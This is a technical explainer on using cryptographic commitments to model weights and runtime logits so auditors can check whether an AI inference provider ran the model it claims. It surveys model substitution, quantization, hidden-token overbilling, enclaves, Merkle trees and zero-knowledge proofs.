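# Cryptographic commitments to model weights and runtime logits for checking how a language model was run

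## What an execution claim is, and why rerunning the model does not settle it

Cryptographic commitments to model weights and runtime logits are a way to check whether a company that sells access to a large language model ran the model it says it ran. The company first publishes a short value that fixes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) without revealing them. With each answer, it provides a second short value that fixes the scores its server used to pick each piece of text. An auditor can later demand a proof that those scores are close to the ones the committed model would have produced. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, February 2026) sets out this design.

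An execution claim is a provider's statement that a given answer came from running a given model on a given prompt under stated settings. The provider is whoever runs the model on their servers. Often the provider also owns the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but once a company has released its weights for download, anyone with enough hardware can sell answers from them. The customer sends a prompt over the internet, receives text, and pays for it.

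Suppose the customer pays for Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion weights. The provider could answer with the 70-billion-weight model from the same family, or with the large model after rounding each weight to eight bits. Both are cheaper to run and will usually produce a decent answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes both substitutions and a more innocent one, in which a provider under heavy load sends requests to whatever variant has spare capacity. In all these cases the execution claim is false, and the customer cannot directly tell.

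### Two incidents

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI first released in July 2025, and many other companies sell access to it. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the model's performance as inconsistent across these vendors, and the company built a public test to compare them. The test covers tool calls, the structured requests a model outputs to run a web search or a calculation. According to the documentation of the testing framework EvalScope, the main score measures how well a vendor's copy agrees with Moonshot's own service on when to make such a call. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, still calls the difference between third-party services and the official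 one "widespread".

None of this proves that anyone cheated. Kimi traced a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's good-faith attempt to run K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The engineer found tool calling broken on the first try, though Moonshot's own endpoint had made 1,286 tool calls on the same benchmark, none of them malformed.

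The other incident occurred in a model owner's own service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and early September. One was in the code that selects the next token. Anthropic's models computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips moved some operations to 32 bits. As a result, parts of the system ranked different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. When they removed the workaround in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed a deeper bug in a fast approximate routine for finding the most likely tokens. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed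 that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected a subset of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the bug, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. (Karvonen and colleagues conflate this bug with another of the three, a server misconfiguration that put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers.) Anthropic unknowingly made false execution claims for some weeks, so a check on such claims is useful to honest providers too.

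### From prompt to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K2's vocabulary has about 160,000 entries, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2-Instruct-0905*, the model's information page. Given the text so far, the model computes one score for every entry. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

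p_i = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i, and the temperature T controls how strongly sampling favours tokens with higher logits. For example, three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 at T = 1, and about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002 at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the server picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

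Servers usually restrict the choice of token first, for example with top-K sampling, which keeps only the K highest logits, often about 20. Most current inference software then adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each remaining logit and picks the token with the largest sum. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a seed, so the same logits and seed always give the same token. The server appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

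Many recent models also involve a second kind of choice, about which parts of the network process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers hold many alternative sub-networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the best few. Kimi K2 has 384 experts and selects 8 per token, so only 32 billion of its trillion weights are used for each token. The router's scores are also logits, in the broad sense of a vector of scores used to make a choice.

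Guo and colleagues divide the process into continuous and discrete parts. The matrix arithmetic is continuous, meaning that a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. Its results vary slightly from run to run. Drawing a token or selecting an expert is discrete, because it is a choice from a finite set. The logits and the seed determine that choice exactly, but a tiny change in the logits can change it.

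Checking a finished text is faster than generating it. A model has to generate tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it. Once the text exists, a computer can run the prompt and answer through the model together and obtain the logits at every position in one parallel pass, known as prefill. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of token-by-token generation. A checker with a copy of the model can therefore assess how plausible each recorded token was without generating the answer again.

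### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store these quantities as floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent for the scale and a fraction for the digits. FP32 uses 32 bits, of which 23 hold the fraction, and gives about seven decimal digits. BF16 uses 16 bits and covers the same range as FP32, but its fraction has only 7 bits, which gives between two and three decimal digits. FP8 uses 8 bits, and its most precise common variant has 3 for the fraction. Fewer bits mean less memory and faster arithmetic, so a provider has an incentive to advertise BF16 but serve FP8.

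Every addition in such a format rounds its result, so the order of the additions matters. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only the even whole numbers. Take 256, 1 and 1:

- (256 + 1) + 1: the first sum, 257, falls halfway between two representable numbers and rounds to 256. Adding the last 1 gives 256 again.
- 256 + (1 + 1): the two small numbers make 2 first, and the total is 258.

FP32 has the same defect, but for whole numbers it starts only at 16,777,216. Graphics processors usually keep running sums in FP32 even when the inputs are BF16, which reduces the discrepancy but does not remove it.

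One layer of a language model adds up thousands of products for each output value. The order of those additions depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. Batch size depends on how many other customers are sending prompts. An honest provider that gets the same prompt twice will therefore often compute slightly different logits, unless it uses special kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chip) that fix the order.

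The difference is usually harmless, but it can change the output when two words fit almost equally well. For example, "because" and "since" might have logits of 12.5625 and 12.5 in one run, which are neighbouring values in BF16. In another run, the last rounding could go the other way and swap the two. Greedy decoding would then write "because" in the first run and "since" in the second. The runs would continue from different text and may never match again. A shared seed does not prevent this, as the server adds the same random numbers to different logits. A near-tie between the eighth and ninth expert has a similar effect inside the network, before any visible word changes.

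Near-ties are common enough to make exact comparison unreliable. In an experiment cited by Karvonen and colleagues, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent one input 1,000 times through the same inference engine running Qwen3-235B with greedy decoding, and got 80 different outputs. Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own local copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 prompts, also with greedy decoding, and the outputs never matched exactly.

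A rerun that reproduces the answer word for word is therefore good evidence for the execution claim, but a mismatch is only very weak evidence against it. A checker can instead run the parallel pass over the recorded text and compare probabilities rather than words. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest of the software methods they examined, but the probabilities shifted between two generations of Nvidia chips and between versions of the same software, so the checker has to decide how much shift to accept. The checker also needs probabilities from the provider, and several large services returned none in the group's March 2025 survey. Most importantly, the checker needs the weights. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, doesn't need the provider's probabilities because it replays an answer under a shared seed, but it still requires a trusted copy of the model, which no outsider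 has when the model is proprietary.

### What tests on the returned text can show

A good deal of work uses only the model's output text. The crudest approach is to train a classifier to recognise a model by its style. This works well for telling model families apart, and Cai and colleagues cite earlier accuracies of about 98%. But when they trained classifiers to tell four models from their rounded versions (FP8 and 8-bit integer), accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing.

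Statistical tests do better. Model equality testing, proposed by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares many answers from the suspect service with many from a trusted copy to test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues uses one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local reference model, then computes where the service's tokens rank in the reference model's probabilities. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. This test needs the reference model's logits, so an outsider auditing a closed model cannot use it.

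A dishonest provider can weaken such tests by cheating only some of the time. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model with answers from the genuine model. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the equality test detected the cheating no more often than its false-alarm rate of 5%.

More recent methods do somewhat better by asking for random choices, which language models make with distinctive biases. Asked for a number between 1 and 100, one model may nearly always answer 42 and another 47. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces an audit called IRIS, which uses short random strings. Within the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, it separated honest from substituted service with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a simulated gateway sent 30% of requests to a different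 commercial model, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time using 80 queries, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. That average covers 218 of 272 model pairs and excludes the 54 hardest, many of which are close relatives. A rounded copy, which the equality test failed to detect, is also a very close relative of the advertised model.

The audits are also cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests relays, which are resellers that pass requests on to other companies' models. The test sends 250 requests for picks from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. Its detection rate was high across 240 pairs of a claimed and a substituted model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) fingerprinted 165 models with one-word answers and could verify a claimed identity with an error rate of 7.3%. One endpoint sold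 as a vendor's own flagship model was statistically indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model.

The meaning of a positive result is much less clear. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model. Bruckner found that 10 of 34 same-model pairs differed by more than the most similar 5% of comparisons between different models. One of those 10 was GPT-4 as served by Microsoft and by OpenAI. If nearly all providers differ from one another, a detected difference is weak evidence of cheating. Miao and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only its settings. For some models, even a neutral system prompt or a modest change in temperature often led the test to reject the endpoint. They state that a purely black-box test cannot distinguish model substitution from other changes in the serving software.

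These tests have further limits that better statistics will not remove. They measure a service's average behaviour on prompts the tester chose, whereas an execution claim concerns one answer to one customer. A relay that recognises the test prompts can send only those to the genuine model. The tester also needs a trusted endpoint for comparison, normally the model owner's, which cannot serve that purpose when the owner is the suspect.

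Checks that rely on the output cannot detect overbilling for hidden tokens. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate tokens before they answer, and some providers hide that chain while charging for it. If a model used 2,000 hidden tokens and the provider billed for 3,000, the answer would be the same. Guo and colleagues therefore consider overbilling a more serious threat than substitution, which at least leaves traces in the output. Bruckner encountered a small version of the problem when some flagship endpoints reported 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer and exposed no reasoning. Bruckner had to exclude them from the study because the replies did not show whether hidden computation had taken place.

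### Commitments, enclaves and proofs

Checking a particular run, including its hidden tokens, requires evidence from inside the server. A provider will not simply hand over its weights and logs, and an auditor has no reason to trust logs that the provider could have written afterwards. A commitment addresses both problems because it is a short value that binds the provider to specific data without revealing that data.

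The usual construction uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. To commit to a message m, the provider picks a random string r, called a salt, and publishes c = Hash(m ‖ r), where ‖ means joining the two end to end. Later it can reveal m and r, and anyone can recompute the hash. The commitment is binding, because nobody can feasibly find another message that fits c. It is also hiding, because nobody can learn anything useful about m from c. Without the salt, someone who suspected that m was one of a few candidates could hash each of them and compare the results with c.

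A Merkle tree is convenient for committing to long data. The provider hashes each piece separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the provider to all the data. To show that one piece belongs to the data, the provider reveals the piece and one neighbouring hash per level, or 20 hashes for a million pieces. CoIn, a 2025 scheme by Sun and colleagues, uses Merkle trees to count hidden reasoning tokens. Guo and colleagues object that a provider could still pad the tree with plausible text from a cheaper model.

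That objection applies well beyond CoIn. A commitment stops the provider from changing the committed values later, but it does not show that they came from the right computation. Verification also requires showing this without exposing the weights, which two tools can do.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which program it loaded, and an outsider can check the signature. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia H100 with and without this protection. The protection reduced throughput by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. This approach requires the auditor to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a provider that wants to run all its traffic this way needs particular Nvidia hardware.

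A zero-knowledge proof replaces that trust with a mathematical check. It is data that lets a verifier confirm that a computation was correct without learning anything about its secret inputs, and with far less work than the computation itself. Producing a proof takes a lot of computation. According to figures quoted by Karvonen and colleagues, zkLLM, a 2024 system, needs 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model. Existing systems of this kind also work on integers, so the provider would have to give up the floating-point arithmetic its chips are built for.

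### The two-commitment scheme

Guo and colleagues keep ordinary fast inference for all customers and reserve the costly proof for a few audited answers. They also drop the demand for an identical rerun. The auditor learns how far the run strayed from a fixed standard, and judges that distance. The steps are these:

1. The model owner publishes a hash of the reference model, the full-precision version of the model on offer. Its weights stay secret, but the owner can no longer exchange them unnoticed.
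2. For each request, the provider's server runs the deployed model, a finite-precision version such as BF16, and records the logits at every discrete decision. It returns the answer, the token count and a salted hash of those logits.
3. The auditor sends prompts that look like any customer's. Only after it has received an answer and the commitment does it identify itself and ask for an audit, so the server had to commit before it knew that anyone would check.
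4. The provider runs the reference model on the same prompt, inside a TEE or under a zero-knowledge proof, with forced decisions: at each step the reference model has to follow the token or expert that the recorded logits dictate. The two runs therefore cannot drift apart as "because" and "since" did. The protected program checks both commitments, checks that the answer and the token count follow from the decisions, and computes the distance between recorded and reference logits at every step. Its output is the distribution of those distances, the logit distance distribution (LDD), with an audit proof that the computation was correct.
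5. The auditor verifies the proof and compares the LDD with the admissible deviation, the largest departure that it accepts as numerical noise. Honest BF16 runs should stay close to the reference model, while FP8 rounding or a smaller model should push more of the distances beyond the limit.

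## Committing to the model's weights

The two-commitment scheme begins with a hash of the reference model. Guo and colleagues write this step as one line of pseudocode and do not specify how to convert the model into a string of bytes. The owner has to choose a format before hashing, because the same weights can be stored in many ways, and each would give a different hash.

### From tensors to a published value

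A model's weights come in named arrays of numbers, known as tensors. Llama-2-70B has 723 of them, nine in each of its 80 layers and three outside the layers. One copy of the model may hold them all in a single file, while another spreads them over fifteen files in a different order. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, a scheme for checking models with public weights, give a procedure that removes this ambiguity:

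1. Sort the tensors alphabetically by name.
2. For each tensor, write out the raw bytes, the number format, the shape and the stride, which describes how the array lies in memory.
3. Hash each of these strings with SHA-256, a standard hash function.
4. Build a Merkle tree over the hashes and publish its root.

The hash has to cover the format and shape because the same bytes can represent different weights. The two bytes 3F 80 (in hexadecimal) represent 1.0 in BF16 but 1.875 in FP16, another 16-bit format. A provider that committed only to the bytes could reveal them honestly and still compute with different numbers.

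The owner publishes the resulting hash with a date, because the commitment has to exist before the answers it covers, and with the model's version, because every update to the model changes the hash. Each answer therefore has to refer to one particular entry. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the model's identifier into the public statement that accompanies every proof. An owner that sent the hash to each customer privately could send them different values. Yao and colleagues record theirs with a shared coordinator, which in their prototype is a program on an Ethereum test network.

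A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB in BF16, at two bytes per weight. The same model takes up 280 GB in FP32 and 70 GB in FP8. A SHA-256 hash of the weights is 32 bytes long in every case.

### Single hash, Merkle tree or polynomial commitment

The simplest commitment is a single hash over all the model's bytes, but a checker needs the entire model to verify it. Guo and colleagues use this form in their pseudocode. In their scheme, the protected program recomputes the hash at every audit and stops if it does not match.

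Committing to a model's weights inside a TEE takes minutes. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from TEEs, gives timings in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. Packing 183 GB of model files into a disk image and building a Merkle tree over it took 4 minutes and 5 seconds, and 554 GB took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. At those rates, 140 GB would take a little over three minutes.

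The same check takes a lot of computation under a zero-knowledge proof, because the provider has to prove every step of the hash function. Solberg (2026) reports that *Sable*, a proof system for integer versions of language models, takes about 2.8 microseconds to prove one step of the hash function BLAKE3, and each step processes 64 bytes. A 140 GB model contains about 2.2 billion 64-byte blocks, so hashing alone would add roughly 1.7 hours to each audit.

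Building a Merkle tree takes about as much computation as a single hash, but the owner can open one tensor at a time. With 723 tensors, the tree has ten levels, so opening a tensor requires the tensor itself and ten hashes, which add 320 bytes. An enclave that loads the model layer by layer can check each tensor as it arrives, without first reading all 140 GB. But anyone who checks an opened tensor also sees it, so the owner of a secret model can open tensors only inside protected hardware or a zero-knowledge proof.

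A polynomial commitment suits zero-knowledge proofs much better. The owner treats the weights as values of a polynomial. For two weights w₀ and w₁, this could be

f(r) = (1 − r)·w₀ + r·w₁

which equals w₀ at r = 0 and w₁ at r = 1. Four weights need two variables, and 70 billion need 37. The proof systems in question can reduce a large matrix multiplication to a claim about the value of f at one random point. Two different sets of weights give polynomials that almost never agree at a random point, so a correct value there is strong evidence that the prover used the committed weights. The polynomial commitment lets the owner prove that value with a short piece of data, without going through all the weights again in the proof.

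The slow step, committing to the weights, happens once, when the owner registers the model. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) committed to the weights of Llama-2-70B on a server with 2 TB of memory. Loading the model and converting it to integers took two and a half hours, and computing the commitment took another 10,553 seconds, or nearly three hours. The weights filled 560 GB at eight bytes per integer. They would have filled 2.24 TB as the 32-byte numbers that the proof system uses, so the software read them from disk in batches.

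Song's commitment is even larger, because it also includes data for bounding rounding errors. It stores 64 bytes per weight, which would be about 4.5 TB for a 70-billion-weight model. The owner also has to prove once that the commitment is well formed. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, this took 3,624 seconds on a consumer graphics card. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a 70-billion-weight model would take about five days on the same card.

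Some polynomial commitments also depend on a trusted setup. Lim and Yong's commitment needs public parameters derived from a secret number, and anyone who knows that number may be able to forge openings. They generated the parameters on their own machine, which is fine for measuring speed, but they call for parameters from an authenticated ceremony for real use.

Solberg's commitment uses only hash functions and needs no such secret, but it gradually leaks the weights. It stores them in an encoded form twice as long as the original, and any half of the encoding is enough to recover them. Each proof reveals a small random part. After T proofs, someone who collected them all would on average have a fraction

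1 − e^(−153·T / 2²²)

of the encoding. This passes one half at about 19,000 proofs, and Solberg therefore restricts the system to open weights. Song proves that every hash-based polynomial commitment has this problem if its proofs keep opening the same encoded data in public. Song's own design avoids it by checking the opened data inside the zero-knowledge proof. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, has a commitment that hides the weights but can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

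*ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for auditing fine-tuning, directly compares the underlying methods, though on records of about 200 bytes. It reports that a salted BLAKE3 hash took 0.079 milliseconds per training step, while BaseFold, the type of polynomial commitment that Solberg uses, took 0.746. Poseidon, a hash function designed to be efficient inside zero-knowledge proofs, took 3.846. An owner that expects all audits to run in a TEE has little reason to use anything more computationally demanding than a Merkle tree.

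Guo and colleagues include a salt in their general definition of a commitment, but their pseudocode hashes the model without one. Omitting it hardly matters for a complete secret model, since nobody can guess 140 GB of weights. But an unsalted hash lets anyone test whether it belongs to a model they already have, which could help customers. For example, with an unsalted hash in a standard byte order, anyone could have tested whether the supposed flagship model that Bruckner could not tell apart from Qwen was an exact copy of Qwen, though changing a single weight would have defeated the test.

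Hashes of small pieces reveal more. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of training, gives the example of one row of a weight matrix rounded to a few bits. The numbers in the row fall in a small range, so an auditor could guess the row, commit to the guess, and check whether the two commitments match. A Merkle tree over a closed model should therefore use a separate salt for each leaf.

### What else the owner has to fix

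The same weights can produce very different answers. A hash of the weights would not have revealed Anthropic's token-selection bug or the wrong decoding settings at some of Kimi K2's vendors. For an execution claim to mean much, the owner also has to commit to at least the following:

- The computation graph, which specifies the operations and the tensors they use. A provider that skips layers, or sends each token of Kimi K2 to four experts when the model calls for eight, can still use only committed weights.
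- The tokenizer, which turns text into tokens. A different revision may split the same prompt differently.
- The normalization constants. Many layers divide their input by √(mean square + ε), where ε is a small number that usually sits in a configuration file and not among the weights.
- The decoding policy, including the temperature, the K in top-K sampling and the rule for when to stop.
- The system prompt and the template that wraps the customer's message, since the model reads both before it answers.

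Song's fourteen-entry list also covers the number formats, the key that seeds the random choices and the rules for forcing output into a requested structure. Without a committed table of tensor positions, a provider could substitute a tensor from one layer for a tensor of the same shape in another.

Guo and colleagues' notation covers part of this list. They define a model as five functions, including one that makes the discrete decisions and one that turns those decisions into text and a token count. In their account of overbilling, the provider runs the network faithfully and changes only the last function. A hash of the weight tensors alone would therefore not detect the fraud they consider most serious, so an implementation has to include the code of these functions in the commitment or in the protected program that the TEE attests.

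Yao and colleagues use a second Merkle root for the graph. They record each operation's name, type and arguments, and the arguments show which outputs feed into which operations. The models they tested have graphs of 1,000 to 5,000 operations. With two roots, an owner that retrains a model without changing its structure has to replace only the root for the weights. For each answer, the provider posts one hash that covers both roots, the input, the output, the type of device, the kernel versions and the number formats. The owner also commits to the numerical tolerances used to decide later disputes.

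Solberg relies on a public registry that lists, for each model release, a commitment to the weights and a digest of every other constant in the integer version, including its scaling exponents and lookup tables. Solberg requires that these values never come from the server, because a server that supplied the digest could choose its own tables. The statement that each proof establishes also includes the decoding policy and its stopping rule. Without the stopping rule, the beginning of any valid answer would also count as valid, so a server could cut answers short.

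Hidden system prompts are harder to accommodate. Solberg rules them out because the client converts the text to tokens itself and must receive the full sequence, including anything the server added. Many commercial providers would not accept that. Song commits to the hidden prompt in a separate part of the model's identifier, and every proof shows, without revealing the text, that the server used it. The owner can change the prompt without committing to the weights again, although the current version still requires repeating the setup proof. In Guo and colleagues' pseudocode, the reference run starts from the auditor's prompt alone. If the server had put a hidden prompt in front of it, the two runs would have had different inputs, and the recorded logits could make an honest server look dishonest. A provider with a confidential prompt would need to add a commitment like Song's.

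### What "full precision" means

Guo and colleagues define the full-precision model as one that does all its continuous calculations over the real numbers, so its logits have no rounding error. No computer can run such a model. In their experiments, the reference run uses FP32 inside an enclave based on TDX, Intel's technology for isolating virtual machines.

An FP32 run is a good reference for checking a BF16 run. Rounding a number to BF16 can change it by up to one part in 256, while rounding it to FP32 changes it by at most one part in about 16.8 million, a limit 65,536 times smaller. FP32 results still depend on the order of the additions, so an owner that wanted one exact answer would also have to commit to the software and the order of operations. A zero-knowledge proof needs one exact answer, since it can only prove a function with a definite result. Solberg and Lim and Yong both make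 the function exact by converting the model to integers, which changes some of the model's answers.

"Full precision" can also refer to the stored weights. Training software often keeps an FP32 copy of the weights, which the owner rounds to BF16 for release. Converting the released weights back to FP32 appends sixteen zero bits to each, which preserves their values exactly but does not restore the bits that rounding removed. An owner could reasonably call either version full precision. For an open model, only the released version makes sense as a reference, because it is the only one outsiders can hash.

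Models made for low precision are harder to check. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in FP8 and released the weights in that format. OpenAI released most of the weights of its gpt-oss models in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each group of 32 weights shares a scale. Tinfoil's image of Kimi K2 stores about a trillion weights in 554 GB, or a little over four bits per weight, while BF16 would need about 2 TB. These models have no public 16-bit original to compare with the provider's weights. Guo and colleagues assume that honest servers use BF16 and count FP8 as an attack, which was reasonable for the four models they tested but would be wrong for DeepSeek-V3.

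The simplest solution is to commit to the low-precision weights and the rule for decoding them. Every MXFP4 weight is one of a few fixed values, such as 1.5, multiplied by a power of two, and FP32 can normally represent the product exactly. The reference model then runs the released weights with FP32 arithmetic. An honest provider may still see sizeable deviations from the reference, because fast FP8 inference rounds the activations (the intermediate values that pass between layers) as well as the weights, and each rounding can change a value by up to one part in 16. The reference run leaves out the activation rounding, even though the model's owner may have intended it. The auditor would have to accept a larger deviation for such a model, which leaves more room for cheating.

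The owner could instead include the activation rounding in the reference. This would bring the reference closer to the intended computation, but it would undermine the distinction between continuous and discrete steps that the scheme relies on. Rounding to FP8 is discontinuous, so two nearly equal inputs can round to neighbouring values that differ by as much as an eighth. Tiny differences between two honest runs could then grow inside the network even with forced decisions.

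In Song's scheme, the owner commits to the bits that the server loads, together with their scales and decoding rules, and never refers to a full-precision model. The owner proves once that the integers used in later proofs match those bits. The proof then checks individual operations against the server's recorded inputs, so it doesn't have to run an idealized model from start to finish. For models released in 8 or 4 bits this is the most convincing answer so far, but the server must commit to many more intermediate values than just the logits.

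Someone other than the model's owner may also have rounded the weights. According to Solberg, FlashProve proves inference of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from a third party's 4-bit release. A commitment to that release identifies the third party's weights, so a provider that advertises only "Llama 4 Maverick" omits whose release it runs, which the customer needs to know.

### Open and closed weights

With open weights, anyone can check that the commitment belongs to the advertised model by downloading the published files, recomputing the commitment with the published procedure and comparing it with the published one. If the scheme uses an integer version of the weights, the conversion must also be reproducible. Lim and Yong registered the same configuration of a 1.1-billion-weight model ten times, and their software printed the same fingerprints for the weights and scales each time. Solberg notes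 that a registry for open models requires no trust beyond this recomputation.

When a model's weights are closed, outsiders can't recompute the hash. As Lim and Yong put it, a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". An owner could hash a small model on launch day, sell it as its flagship, and pass every audit by serving that same small model. Less blatantly, it could round the weights to FP8 and publish the hash of the rounded weights as that of the full-precision model. If the server then ran those weights with BF16 arithmetic, the auditor would see only ordinary BF16 noise. Guo and colleagues' scheme can detect a substitution made after the commitment but not one made before it. This is a serious gap because they designed the scheme mainly for closed commercial services.

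Lim and Yong cite the Hollow-LLM attack of Gong, Liu and Li, which shows that the structure of committed private weights can let a provider satisfy a model's equations without doing the advertised amount of computation. Solberg's security argument assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for an open model, but the owner of a closed model would have to prove it separately.

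With a closed commitment, the owner still risks a failed audit if they quietly replace the model during busy hours or give reviewers one model and paying customers another. To connect the commitment to the advertised product, an outside evaluator could run benchmarks on the committed weights inside a TEE and publish the scores next to the hash. Later audits would then tie a customer's answers to a model with known scores. Lim and Yong also want registries to publish evidence of a model's behaviour along with its commitment. A commitment alone doesn't show that a model works, since they could have committed to their first integer conversion, which produced nonsense and had to be repaired.

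A digital signature can establish who published a set of weights. Tools such as Sigstore's Model Transparency let an owner sign model files and let anyone who downloads them verify the signature. This protects against a relay that invents a commitment in the owner's name. It does not show that a closed model is the one named, since the owner can sign any weights under that name. Tinfoil objects that checking a signature at download does not protect the files afterwards, since someone who controls the host machine could alter the disk before the server reads the weights.

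### Binding the commitment to the weights a server loads

Ordinary attestation covers an enclave's state at startup, but the inference server reads the weights from disk later. Tinfoil's Modelwrap tool addresses this by making the enclave start with both the expected Merkle root and a mechanism that enforces it.

Tinfoil downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, the main public site for open weights, and checks the files against the site's checksums. It arranges the files in a standard way and packs them into a read-only disk image. A Linux tool then divides the image into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. Each node of the tree covers 128 nodes or blocks below it, so the tree adds only about 0.8% to the size of the image, or about 1.1 GB for a 140 GB model.

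Tinfoil puts the root into the kernel command line, the list of settings the operating system receives when it starts. The chip includes this line in its signed attestation. When the inference server later reads a block, the Linux kernel's dm-verity feature hashes the block, follows the tree up to the root and compares the result with the attested value. If they differ, the read fails. vLLM can run on top of dm-verity without modification. Android phones have used the same mechanism to protect their system files since 2013.

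The checks make loading a model from a fast disk about 80% slower. The slowdown affects only server startup, because the weights then stay in the graphics processor's memory and inference runs at full speed. After that, the guarantee depends on the enclave protecting the memory and the attested software using the weights properly. Customers can verify the attestation on every request, whereas Guo and colleagues' auditor looks at a small sample. However, Tinfoil has to run its entire service on hardware with enclave support. The two approaches could be combined by having the enclave that performs an audit load the reference weights through dm-verity, so that it would not have to hash the whole model first.

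Modelwrap works with private weights too. The model's owner builds the image and can encrypt the disk so that only an attested enclave receives the key, which keeps the weights secret even from Tinfoil. Customers see the same root in every attestation, so they know the weights have not changed. For a public model, they can rebuild the image from the Hugging Face files and confirm that the root matches.

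## Committing to the logits behind each token and routing choice

The commitment to the weights fixes the model that the provider is supposed to run. The second commitment covers a single answer and fixes the logits behind every token the server drew and every expert it selected. Guo and colleagues record the logits because choosing a token or expert from them is repeatable, although computing them is noisy.

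### The hybrid computation model

Guo and colleagues call their five-function description of a model the hybrid computation model. The functions act on a hidden state h, the vector of numbers that the network carries from one operation to the next:

- E turns the prompt x into the first state, h₀.
- F does the continuous work. It takes the previous state and computes an intermediate state h̃ᵢ and the logits ℓᵢ.
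- S makes the discrete decision dᵢ from the logits and some random bits rᵢ.
- G feeds the decision back into the network, which gives the next state hᵢ.
- D turns the list of all N decisions into the answer y and the token count T.

In symbols:

h₀ ← E(x)

(h̃ᵢ, ℓᵢ) ← F(hᵢ₋₁)

dᵢ := S(ℓᵢ, rᵢ)

hᵢ ← G(h̃ᵢ, dᵢ)

(y, T) := D(d₁, …, d_N)

The arrow ← marks a continuous step, which is subject to rounding noise, and the sign := marks an exact one.

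Each step is one decision, either a token choice or an expert selection. In a dense model, which has no experts, every step chooses one token. According to AgentWiki, Kimi K2 has 61 layers, all but one with experts, so it makes 60 expert selections and one token choice for each token it writes. The function D has to discard the expert selections before counting tokens. It also has to count hidden reasoning tokens but leave them out of the answer.

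### One token, step by step

For example, a small model might have a single expert layer that holds four experts and uses two per token. The text so far is "We stayed inside", the temperature is 1, and the next word could be "because" or "since".

1. F runs the network up to the router, which scores the four experts 1.9, 0.4, 1.7 and −0.6.
2. S takes the two highest scores and selects experts 1 and 3. This decision needs no random bits.
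3. G sends the hidden state to those two experts.
4. F runs the experts and the rest of the network. It gives "because" a logit of 12.5625 and "since" 12.5, with every other token far behind.
5. S derives a random number for each token from the seed, say 0.40 for "because" and 0.45 for "since". The sums are 12.9625 and 12.95, so it picks "because".
6. G adds "because" to the text, and F starts on the next token.

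The decisions happen in steps 2 and 5. Anyone who has the four router scores, the token logits and the seed can repeat both decisions with a few additions and comparisons, without running the network. If the server saves those numbers at every step, it has saved enough to reproduce the whole answer.

This works only if everyone agrees on every detail of S, including how to break ties, which are common among scores in a 16-bit format. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation of the expert layers of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's successor to K2. The implementation converts the router's score for each of 896 experts to a value between 0 and 1, adds a correction specific to that expert, and selects the 16 experts with the highest sums. It breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered expert. A program that broke them the other way could select a different expert from identical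 scores. The token draw could also differ between chips, because S computes logarithms to produce its random numbers and two chips may round a logarithm differently. The protected program that later checks the record therefore has to use the server's arithmetic for this part.

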